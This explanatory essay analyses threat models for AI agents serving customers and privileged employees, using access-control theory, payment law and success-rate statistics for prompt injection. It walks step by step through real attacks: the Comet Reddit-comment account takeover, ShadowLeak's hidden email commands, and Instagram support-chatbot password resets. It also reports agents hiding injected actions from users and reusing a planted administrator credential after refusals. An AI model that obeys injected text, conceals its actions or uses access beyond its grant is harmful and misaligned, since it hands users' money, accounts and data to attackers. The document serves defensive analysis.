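# Threat models for AI agents serving privileged employees and ordinary customers

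## How a manipulated agent uses another person's authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching an inbox, querying a database, filling in a form, or sending a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. To act for someone, the agent needs that person's access. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker who steers the agent this way can use everything the agent can access, without stealing a password.

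Suppose the same email reaches a shopper, whose AI assistant tracks orders and claims refunds, and a payroll clerk at a company of 1,000 people, whose agent answers questions about pay and keeps deposit details current. Below an ordinary notice about a late delivery, a paragraph tells any AI reading it to replace the bank details on every record it can edit with the attacker's, forward the latest statements to the attacker, and leave both steps out of its summary. Both agents run on the same model, and both comply. The shopper's assistant can edit only the shopper's refund account, so the attacker gets the next refund and a list of past purchases. The clerk's agent can edit the deposit details of all 1,000 employees, so the attacker gets their pay slips, with names, home addresses and tax numbers, and then their salaries on payday.

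The shopper is an ordinary customer with legitimate access only to their own accounts and data. The clerk is a privileged insider, an employee or contractor with access to other people's data or money, or to systems that many people share.

### The attacker, the principal and the credential

A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack a system and how. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on the attacker's goals, background knowledge and capabilities. The sender of the invented email wants money and personal data. The sender knows nothing about either agent's tools, and so asks for "every record you can edit". The sender can only send mail, but that is enough because these attacks work through what the agent reads and need no access to the model.

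The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from access control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) used it for the entity that receives authorizations and is therefore "the unit of accountability". Accountability matters here because if the clerk's agent changes 1,000 bank details under the clerk's account, the payroll log will record the changes as the clerk's.

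*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes permissions, grants and credentials. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as editing one employee's deposit details. A grant is the policy decision that confers permissions, and a credential (a token, a key, a logged-in session) lets its holder use them.

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types to the agent, for instance when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund limit. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the agent reads while working, as with the email. Siu and colleagues object to definitions that count any instruction found in data as an attack, since a clerk may properly ask an agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's memo. They define an indirect injection as a case where the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give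 it, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The same sentence can be a legitimate request in one inbox and an attack in another, so a filter that checks only wording will block some legitimate requests and miss some attacks.

A language model also cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers fixed that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, and David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the vulnerability. He advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. At worst, an attacker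 could use the shopper's assistant to misdirect a refund or the clerk's agent to steal a payroll.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two ideas from the 1970s and 1980s frame most of the current thinking. One is least privilege, among the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave three reasons. The rule limits the damage from an accident or error, it cuts down the interactions among privileged programs, and when someone suspects misuse it leaves fewer programs to audit. An agent answering one employee's question about one pay slip needs to read one record. In practice it usually runs on standing access, permission that the clerk holds all the time whether or not it is in use. (The main alternative is just-in-time access, which expires by itself.)

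Least privilege removes only the permissions a task does not need, which limits its protection against injection. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents different permissions over a synthetic shop's data and hid an instruction in one support note. Their least-privilege setup, based mostly on the database vendors' own guidance, generally stopped agents from deleting whole tables but let them delete rows. On four of the database engines, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, it barely changed the loss of original rows, and between a third and a little over half of that loss came from deletions specified in the injected note. These figures come from a recount done after the planned analysis, on small open-weight models, so the rates may not carry over to stronger models, but the mechanism should. For example, a payroll agent that must update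 bank details for its ordinary work can also update them for an attacker.

The other idea is the confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority induces to use its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduces the name with what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had to record statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records in a file called BILL. A user learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and let the compiler write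 over the bills.

The user could not have done this alone, which is the informal test for a confused deputy. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to all files in other directories, because people have good reasons to send output there. It cannot keep a list of sensitive names, because somebody would have to update it for each new file. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for BILL could not direct output there.

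In the payroll agent's case, the email's author corresponds to Hardy's user and the clerk's credential to the program's licence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes injection as untrusted content borrowing the human's authority. The agent's case is worse, because an injected email can determine both the action and its target, whereas Hardy's user controlled one input to a program whose behaviour was otherwise fixed. Capabilities alone do not solve this. If the model decides which capability to present, an email that sways the model also sways that decision. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and wants the safeguards in ordinary code outside the model.

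### Five questions

The comparison between the shopper and the clerk comes down to five questions, and they apply to any agent.

| Question | Shopper's assistant | Payroll clerk's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can put text before the agent? | Anyone with the email address; any shop or reviewer whose page it opens | Anyone with the email address; every employee who writes to payroll |
| Whose credentials does it use? | The shopper's | The clerk's, issued by the employer |
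| What do those credentials reach? | One refund account and one order history | Deposit details and pay records for 1,000 people |
| How soon would someone notice? | When a refund fails to arrive | On payday for the money; perhaps never for the copied pay slips |
| Can anyone undo the harm, and who pays? | The shop may repeat the refund; otherwise the shopper pays | The employer, which still owes the wages; nobody can recall the pay slips |

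The top row is nearly the same for both agents because almost every useful agent reads untrusted text, meaning any content that someone outside the principal's trust could have written. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both a resource the agent has permission to read and a channel for hostile instructions. Giving an agent permission to read the inbox therefore also exposes the agent to any hostile instructions sent there.

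Experimental evidence suggests that users may not notice when an agent has been manipulated. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios, its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message gets the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user sees a normal, helpful list. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. A record of the agent's actions usually exists, but the researchers consider such logs too long and complicated for people to inspect in practice. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a related concern about relying on records instead of prevention, observing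 that a thief who breaks into a flimsy cabinet with a good padlock leaves visible damage, while a clever intruder in a computer can erase the traces.

Whether the harm can be reversed depends heavily on factors outside the model. Kaya and colleagues tried to recover the data after each mistake and counted only the losses that remained. With default settings, agents permanently lost protected rows in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, a database that takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, compared with 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. These numbers need care because the test setup had purged the log from which MySQL might have rebuilt its data, and more than half of the losses across all engines affected only a backup copy.

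Backups cannot undo a disclosure. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that neither detection nor recovery can replace prevention against irreversible harm. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action, which holds for an agent that emails the pay slips unsupervised but not for one that must wait for a person to approve outgoing mail.

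### Measuring reach

An agent's reach is everything its credentials let it read, change, send or delete. Security writers often call this the "blast radius", and some define it precisely with a permission graph. The graph has a node for each person, program and resource, and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first may access or influence the second. Siu and colleagues give the simplest case, in which an arrow runs from user A to A's calendar but not to B's. An agent's reach is then the set of resource nodes one can get to by following arrows from the agent. *SoK*, a survey of trust and authorization in agents by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), reports this definition from earlier graph-based work. One can compute the set by starting at the agent, adding everything one arrow away, then everything one arrow from those, and stopping when nothing new turns up. Following the arrows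 backwards from the agent gives the people and sources that can influence it, and so shows who can put text in front of it.

The trouble comes from what an agent can reach after its first step. Saltzer and Schroeder ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, and whether O'Hara can change who may change that list. The clerk's agent can read the inbox. If password-reset links for the benefits portal arrive there, the agent can reach the portal too, although nobody granted it access. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems that investigate cloud security, points out that underestimating reach is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate pushes the most dangerous asset down the list of things to fix.

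Kaya and colleagues saw agents follow an arrow of this sort without being asked to by an attacker. The researchers had planted an administrator's credential in an ordinary application table. In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents under least privilege read the credential and used it, mostly after the database had refused a command. This was rare overall, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. The agents' own permissions did not let them alter a table's structure, but a correct graph would have shown that they could do so with the administrator's credential.

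*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a sensible boundary for an agent's reach, counting what one mistake or compromise can affect "before a new authorization decision is required". That includes a network route or a helper service that acts without requiring approval, but not a payment that needs a second person's approval. The list of tools in an agent's instructions will usually understate this reach.

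For agents that hand work to other agents, *Bounded Agents* (2026) turns the measure into a constraint. Each resource r gets a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and each agent in the chain gets a ceiling β<sub>max</sub>, from which its actions draw down a running total β<sub>consumed</sub>. The maximal reach of agent p is

BR<sub>max</sub>(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β<sub>max</sub>(p) − β<sub>consumed</sub>(p) }

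where R(S(p)) is the set of resources within p's delegated scope. In words, p can touch what is in scope and still affordable. If every delegation narrows the scope and never enlarges the remaining budget, a simple induction shows that no agent in the chain can reach more than the one that delegated to it. Capturing a sub-agent then gains the attacker only that sub-agent's share. Tymshare's compiler broke the condition at the first step, since a user with no access to the bills had called on a program that could overwrite them.

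The number of nodes alone doesn't measure harm, because a thousand public product pages count the same as a thousand pay slips. Shi and colleagues score an action on how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse and how widely its effects spread, and take the highest of the three scores as the risk. Using the highest score rather than the average keeps a severe leak from being rated "moderate" because it touched only one file.

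### What an average loss leaves out

Comparing agents' expected losses in money also requires the probability that each agent is compromised. Nagaraj and Lee borrow the formula banks use for bad loans and define expected harm as probability × severity × blast radius. The example below uses invented figures and combines severity and blast radius into a single loss per compromise.

| | Customer agents | Employee agents |
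|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Chance of compromise, per agent per year | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loss per compromise | $500 | $5,000,000 |
| Expected compromises per year | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Average loss per year | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The two groups of agents have the same average annual loss, but the employee agents' losses vary far more from year to year. If compromises are independent, the customer agents suffer between about 940 and 1,060 of them in 19 years out of 20, so a company can budget for them much as it does for card fraud. The employee agents cause no loss in roughly 90% of years, but on average once a decade they cause a loss of $5 million. A manager who looked at the past five years would probably see no losses from the employee agents and conclude that the controls work. The customer losses are spread across a thousand people, who each lose $500 unless the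 company reimburses them, while the large loss falls on one employer and on whoever's data or money the employee handled.

The bigger problem is the 0.1%, which need not be the same for both groups because attackers choose where to spend their effort. Cormac Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many victims there are, from targeted ones, which need work for each victim. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to find victims who are worth much more than average and whose value is visible from outside. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) adds that a mass attack must be profitable on average. The name of the owner's dog may open the occasional bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs more than the accounts would yield.

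In an invented example, tailoring an attack to one agent costs $10,000 and the attacker keeps everything the victim loses. Attacking a $500 customer then loses money even if the attack always works, while attacking a $5 million employee agent is profitable on average if the chance of success exceeds 0.2%. A determined attacker can also try repeatedly. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the share of attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would do worse, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, if the extra attention from attackers raised the employee agents' yearly chance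 of compromise from 0.1% to 1%, their average loss would be $5 million, ten times that of the customers.

Cheap AI weakens the protection that ordinary customers have had from being unprofitable targets. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that attackers went after generic valuables such as card numbers because working out what each victim had to lose took manual labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will cut the cost of tailoring attacks to each victim. If a tailored attack costs $1 and has a 0.2% chance of success, it breaks even against a customer with $500 to lose.

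The example also assumes that compromises happen independently, which is not true of identical agents. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical attack texts, all based on the pretence that the agent was inside a simulation. Between them, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In the extreme case, the 0.1% would be the yearly chance that someone discovers one text that works on every agent in a group. The average loss would still be $500,000 a year for each group, but it would come as a single $500 million event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, and adding more agents of the same kind would not smooth it out.

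In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the attacker's takings grow with the number of agents but the cost of the attack does not, so a large uniform fleet becomes an attractive target in its own right. Their parameters are illustrative and not calibrated to real deployments, and a text that takes over every agent at once is an extreme case. But an attacker whose text worked on only 2% of the million customer agents would still take $10 million, twice the loss from a compromised employee agent, and no single victim would lose more than $500.

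## Assistants that act for one customer

Browser, email and shopping assistants use one customer's existing logins, so they can do roughly what that customer could do by hand. A browser agent such as Perplexity's Comet clicks and types in the same browser where its user has a bank, an inbox and a few shops open. ChatGPT can search a Gmail account that its user has connected. A shopping assistant compares products and fills in the checkout form with a saved card.

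Almost anyone can put text in front of such an agent. In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic says that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and page script could carry hostile instructions. An attacker can also leave instructions in a comment on a page that someone else owns.

### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

In July 2025 Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found a way to take over a Comet user's Perplexity account with a comment on Reddit. Brave makes a competing browser with its own assistant, so it had an interest in the result, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), describe the demonstration:

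1. The attacker posts a Reddit comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A user opens the page and clicks Comet's button for a summary. Comet sends part of the page to its language model without separating it from the user's request.
3. The model follows the comment. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
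4. It visits Perplexity's login page at an address with an extra dot on the end. The browser treats this as a different site, where the existing login doesn't apply, so the agent can enter the email address and make Perplexity send a one-time password.
5. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the one-time password.
6. It replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the password. The attacker reads the reply and logs in.

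The user only clicked a summary button once. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading data on another. The policy gave no protection here because the agent itself moved between the sites with the user's full privileges. The one-time password also failed, because it proves identity only if nobody except the account's owner can read the inbox, and Comet could read it.

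An attentive victim might find the reply the same day, since it would be public on Reddit, presumably under the victim's own name. But the attacker needs only the few minutes before the code expires.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, then added a note that further testing showed the fix was still incomplete. Brave's team later found related flaws in other AI browsers, including one involving instructions that people cannot see in screenshots. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes the team's conclusion that the whole category of AI browsers has the problem.

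An email assistant can be easier to attack because the attacker can send it text directly. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which writes long reports from many sources, when it is connected to Gmail and can browse the web. The attacker sends an email containing commands in tiny or white-on-white type. When the user later gives the agent an ordinary task involving the inbox, it reads the commands and sends private data from the inbox to the attacker. The victim doesn't have to open the email. Radware points out that the data leaves from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer or the employer's network cannot detect the transfer. The victim might therefore never find out about the theft, unlike the Comet victim. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak"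 Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

### How often attackers succeed

Both of those attacks were demonstrations against 2025 products, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. The standard early measure was AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, in settings such as banking and travel. Each test pairs one of these with an attacker's task and plants the attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads. Developers still cite it. For example, VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that Meta's guardrails cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. But AgentDojo's stock attacks are fixed, so a defence that does well against them can still fail against an attacker who adapts. Nasr and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), therefore paid people to write new injections for AgentDojo tasks,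 against ten models and five defences. An injection counted as successful only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, a stricter test than the paper's automated attacks had to meet.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a larger competition based on the same idea, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. Indirect injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, against 5.7% for direct ones. For prohibited actions, the category closest to a tricked payment, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. (These averages evidently cover only some of the attempts, because the rate for both kinds together is 12.7%, not 3.4%.) Models of that generation were much better at refusing a user than at ignoring instructions in a document, so they were poorly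 suited to assistants that mostly read documents.

The rates of 0.5% to 8.5% from Dziemian and colleagues' 2026 competition can't be compared directly with these, since most attacks there also had to stay hidden from the user. Contestants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools, such as email or shopping functions, and in 3.1% against agents that operated a screen. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the competition closed, so the contestants had not run out of ideas.

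Gray Swan, the security company that hosted that competition, turned the attacks into a benchmark and keeps adding to it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) gives September results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Each column shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the number of attempts in its heading.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
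|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | | | 9.2% |
| Most other frontier models | | | 24% to 53% |

This is real progress, but the numbers depend heavily on the attacker. When Opus 5 came out, the news site The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the same benchmark. By September Gray Swan had added newer attacks and scenarios, and the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. (Anthropic had also changed the set-up so that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered some requests.)

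A test with coding agents shows a much larger swing. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts on Opus 5. A new version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer, succeeded in 91% of attempts on the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Shade had been trained on those scenarios and had 200 tries at each.

The test closest to a customer's browser agent used 110 web environments with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, in ten of the environments. No attack succeeded after Anthropic switched on "auto mode", which checks incoming text for injections and uses a second program to block dangerous actions. This good result comes from the product's safeguards as much as from the model. But zero successes in 1,100 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about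 0.27%, even if each attempt is independent. The attackers had also developed their texts against an older model, Opus 4.7, and had no chance to adapt them to auto mode.

The model a customer chooses may not be the one that reads a hostile web page. Anthropic's products pass some requests to an older model when a filter detects possible cyber or biological misuse. Of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards, 21 came in attempts where this handoff had happened, and 20 of those 21 attacks worked on Opus 4.8.

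Improvement also varies with how malicious text reaches the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), from late September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but followed malicious instructions more readily than earlier models in one situation. The blog post *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), from Digital Matters, identifies that situation as when users paste in the text themselves. Customers often do this with suspicious emails or instructions from a forum.

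### Many cheap attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. This formula is useful for small numbers of attempts but overestimates the risk for large ones. In older results, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

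Repeated attempts break fewer scenarios than the average success rate suggests, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the average rate is 5%. If every scenario has a 5% rate, 100 attempts will break nearly all of them. If half have a 10% rate and the other half are immune, the average is still 5%, but attackers will never break more than half. The weak scenarios break quickly, and later attempts are mostly wasted on the strong ones. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate when operating a screen without safeguards rose from 17.8% to 78.6% over 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%.

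Anthropic argues that a real attacker might not get 200 attempts, because attackers usually don't know the details of their target's set-up and repeated tries make detection more likely. This is a fair point about a company's private agent, but it is weaker for a consumer assistant, because the attacker can subscribe to the same product, fill an inbox with invented mail and practise there. On the September benchmark, five of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, so an attacker using texts of that quality would need about 1,400 runs to find one that worked. At a hypothetical price of five cents a run, that would cost about $70.

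The attacker would then send everyone the text that worked. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every agent that summarises it. A text that worked once doesn't work every time, though. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Real inboxes also differ from the attacker's practice inbox, which should lower the rate further. The provider can see the practice runs, since they happen on its own servers, and may close the account or train a filter on them. But it has to act before the mailing, and the attack can still go ahead if one working text survives until then.

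### One person's accounts, and what they open

The damage to each victim is limited first to what an attacker can do through that person's online accounts. The attacker can't move more than the balance and available credit, and a bank's daily transfer limit may cap the loss well below that. These limits hold even when the model is completely fooled, because the bank enforces them in its own systems. A limit that the customer can raise from the same logged-in session offers much less protection, since the agent can raise it too. Chaikin and Sahib also want the browser to ask the user before any sensitive action, such as sending an email. This check would have interrupted the Comet attack if it had covered the Reddit reply.

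An assistant that can read a customer's inbox can expose the customer's other accounts, because their password resets and login codes arrive there. The Comet attack reached a Perplexity account this way, and the same method could work against an account at a shop or phone company that emails its login codes. A physical security key would prevent this, because no login code would pass through anything the agent can read.

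A customer may also be someone's employee, so a personal assistant becomes a privileged insider's agent as soon as its user signs in to a work account. The employer may not know that the assistant exists. Radware's attack involved enterprise Gmail accounts, and Radware lists deal data, legal strategy and credentials among the things that could leak. An assessment of Comet for organisations, published by the United Nations University, describes how a consumer browser agent can get around an employer's controls. Companies' data-loss prevention software inspects outgoing data for things like customer records. Comet summarises the records in ordinary prose before the software can inspect them, and the software may not recognise the summary. The assessment also warns of hijacked forms that transfer funds and of messages that appear to come from the employee.

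### Who pays for a tricked payment

A bank cannot reverse the theft of a customer's emails, but payment law does deal with stolen money. Suppose a browser agent reads a web page containing malicious instructions and sends $900 from its user's bank account to an attacker. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that does not benefit the consumer. Carelessness does not raise the limits on a customer's liability, which depend on how quickly the customer reports the problem. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it is liable for at most $50. After that the limit is $500, and a customer who fails to report a transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it can also lose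 whatever the thief takes after those 60 days.

An important exception for agents is that a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the "access device", meaning a card, code or other way into the account. Under the official commentary, this applies even when that person goes beyond their permission. If someone lends a debit card to a cousin for groceries and the cousin buys a television, the cardholder pays, unless the cardholder had already told the bank that the cousin's permission was over. The exception does not cover a thief who gets the card or code by robbery or fraud, so the customer stays protected in that case.

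If the agent leaks a login and the attacker uses it to move the $900, the customer has a strong claim because the attacker initiated the transfer with a credential obtained by fraud.

The case is harder when the agent makes the payment itself. The customer can argue that the attacker initiated the payment, using the agent as an instrument, and that nobody gave the attacker any authority. The bank can reply that the agent is the customer's own software, so the customer initiated the transfer. Or it can reply that the customer furnished the access device to the company running the agent, which then exceeded its permission as the cousin did. This second argument has to refer to the company because the regulation counts only people and organisations as persons. The customer would lose $50 or less under their own reading and the full $900 under the bank's. The wording of the regulation does not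 settle which reading is correct. Both of the bank's arguments depend on the customer having given the agent access, so giving access weakens the customer's position, though the customer might still win.

Credit cards fall under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which caps the holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. That rule also doesn't treat use by someone with "apparent authority" as unauthorised, so a similar dispute could arise over a shopping agent with a saved card.

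Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A customer who asked an agent to summarise a page did not want to send €900 to a stranger. The bank may argue that it received consent in the agreed form because someone entered the right credentials and approval code, but a record that someone used the credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer is liable for at most €50, and for nothing if they could not have detected the misuse before the payment.

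A customer who is grossly negligent with security credentials loses that protection. A bank could argue that letting an agent read approval codes is gross negligence, though a customer who was using a widely sold product as its maker intended would have a decent counterargument. The directive generally requires strong authentication for online payments, with a code tied to the specific amount and payee. A person who approves the payment on a phone can therefore see the attacker's name and the €900 before agreeing. An agent that can read and enter the code removes that check and leaves a record that looks like the customer's consent.

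## Customer service agents that hold staff powers

The support agent on a shop's website works with the shop's credentials, whereas a shopping assistant works with the shopper's own logins. The support agent needs the shop's credentials because customers ask it for things they can't do themselves, such as issuing a refund or getting back into a locked account. It therefore has a privileged insider's access while serving ordinary customers. Its job is to talk to strangers, so an attacker can message it directly instead of hiding instructions in an email or a web page.

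Meta ran such an agent for Instagram users who had lost access to their accounts. For about six weeks in spring 2026, attackers took over other people's accounts, mostly by asking the agent for access.

### Six weeks of password resets

Meta had good reasons to automate account recovery. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta credits AI with making recovery faster and simpler, and reports a relative increase of more than 30% that year in the success rate for hacked accounts in the US and Canada. In March, Meta (2026) announced a support assistant that could carry out requests, including password resets, as well as answer questions. The company had begun offering it to some people who couldn't log in.

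Press reports refer to the abused tool as this support assistant, while Meta's legal letters call it High Touch Support. A video that the attackers circulated shows how they used it. Krebs on Security (2026) and Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot*, describe these steps:

1. The attacker picks an account and connects through a VPN, a service that makes the connection appear to come from near the owner's home. This avoids Instagram's automated protections.
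2. The attacker requests a password reset and chooses to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes one such message, which begins "Just link my new email address" and ends with a thank-you.
4. The system sends a code to the new address, and the attacker copies the code into the chat.
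5. The chat displays a "Reset Password" button. The attacker chooses a new password and takes the account.

Franceschi-Bicchierai confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code. Meta describes a reset link instead of a code. The fourth step proved only that the attacker could read their own mail, although it looks like a security check.

Meta reported 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine, in a filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The filing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Instructions also began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, according to Krebs on Security, so publicity may have exposed the abuse before Meta's monitoring did. In March, Meta had announced AI that stopped a takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The VPN would have hidden the new location.

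The true number of victims may be lower. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports 37 potentially affected users in that state and calls the number an upper bound. Meta counted people whose password someone reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of those presumed outsiders may have been the owners, because an owner with a new email address made the same request as a thief, which presumably makes the two hard to tell apart afterwards. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the national filing's figure of 20,225.

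*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gives larger figures from Meta's internal documents. About 34,000 accounts were affected, attackers breached 20,000 of them, and more than 3,500 lost their usernames. In the other 14,000 cases, a reset might have gone through but a second login check kept the attacker out, though Isaac and Tan don't say so.

The attackers wanted some accounts for their audiences and others for their usernames. They posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of a senior Space Force official, and they claimed to have taken short usernames with a combined resale value of more than $500,000. The Obama White House account was also hijacked that weekend, but Meta disputes that the attackers used this method on it, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

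Attackers could read account holders' private messages, birth dates and contact details and could reach linked services. Meta says it doesn't know what they looked at. Victims told 404 Media that they couldn't escalate the problem to a human. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity before logging in again. It offered no identity theft protection, according to the Maine filing. The Next Web also relays reports of further takeovers on 2 June, a day after Meta's spokesperson said the problem was fixed.

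### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Krebs on Security and Franceschi-Bicchierai both write that attackers "tricked" the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security, compares the chatbot to human support staff, whom callers can also talk into giving them access to someone else's account. If this is right, the weakness was in the model, and one that was harder to fool would have prevented at least some of the takeovers.

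Meta disagrees, and wrote in its letter to Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". The company blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address in the request matched the address on the account. If this is right, a better model would have made little difference, because the model was only supposed to pass the address along and other software was supposed to check it.

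Meta has an obvious interest in blaming an ordinary bug, because it was introducing automated customer service agents for other businesses that same month (as Isaac and Tan report). But the attackers' messages mostly support its explanation. They contained only a false claim to own an account, with no disguised commands or elaborate story. An honest user who had lost access to an old mailbox could have typed the same words. Willison (2026) says the attack hardly counts as prompt injection. No model, however capable, can tell from those words who typed them. A more cautious model might have asked for proof of identity, or compared the address it was given with the one on file if it could see it. That would have helped somewhat, but a rejected attacker can open another chat.

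Still, "functioned as intended" understates the problem with the design. Someone at Meta decided that a person who had not logged in could supply a new address in a chat, and that the chat could then start a reset. Willison advises companies not to connect a support bot to anything that allows a complete account takeover in one step. His advice holds under either explanation, since one missing check should not be enough to lose an account.

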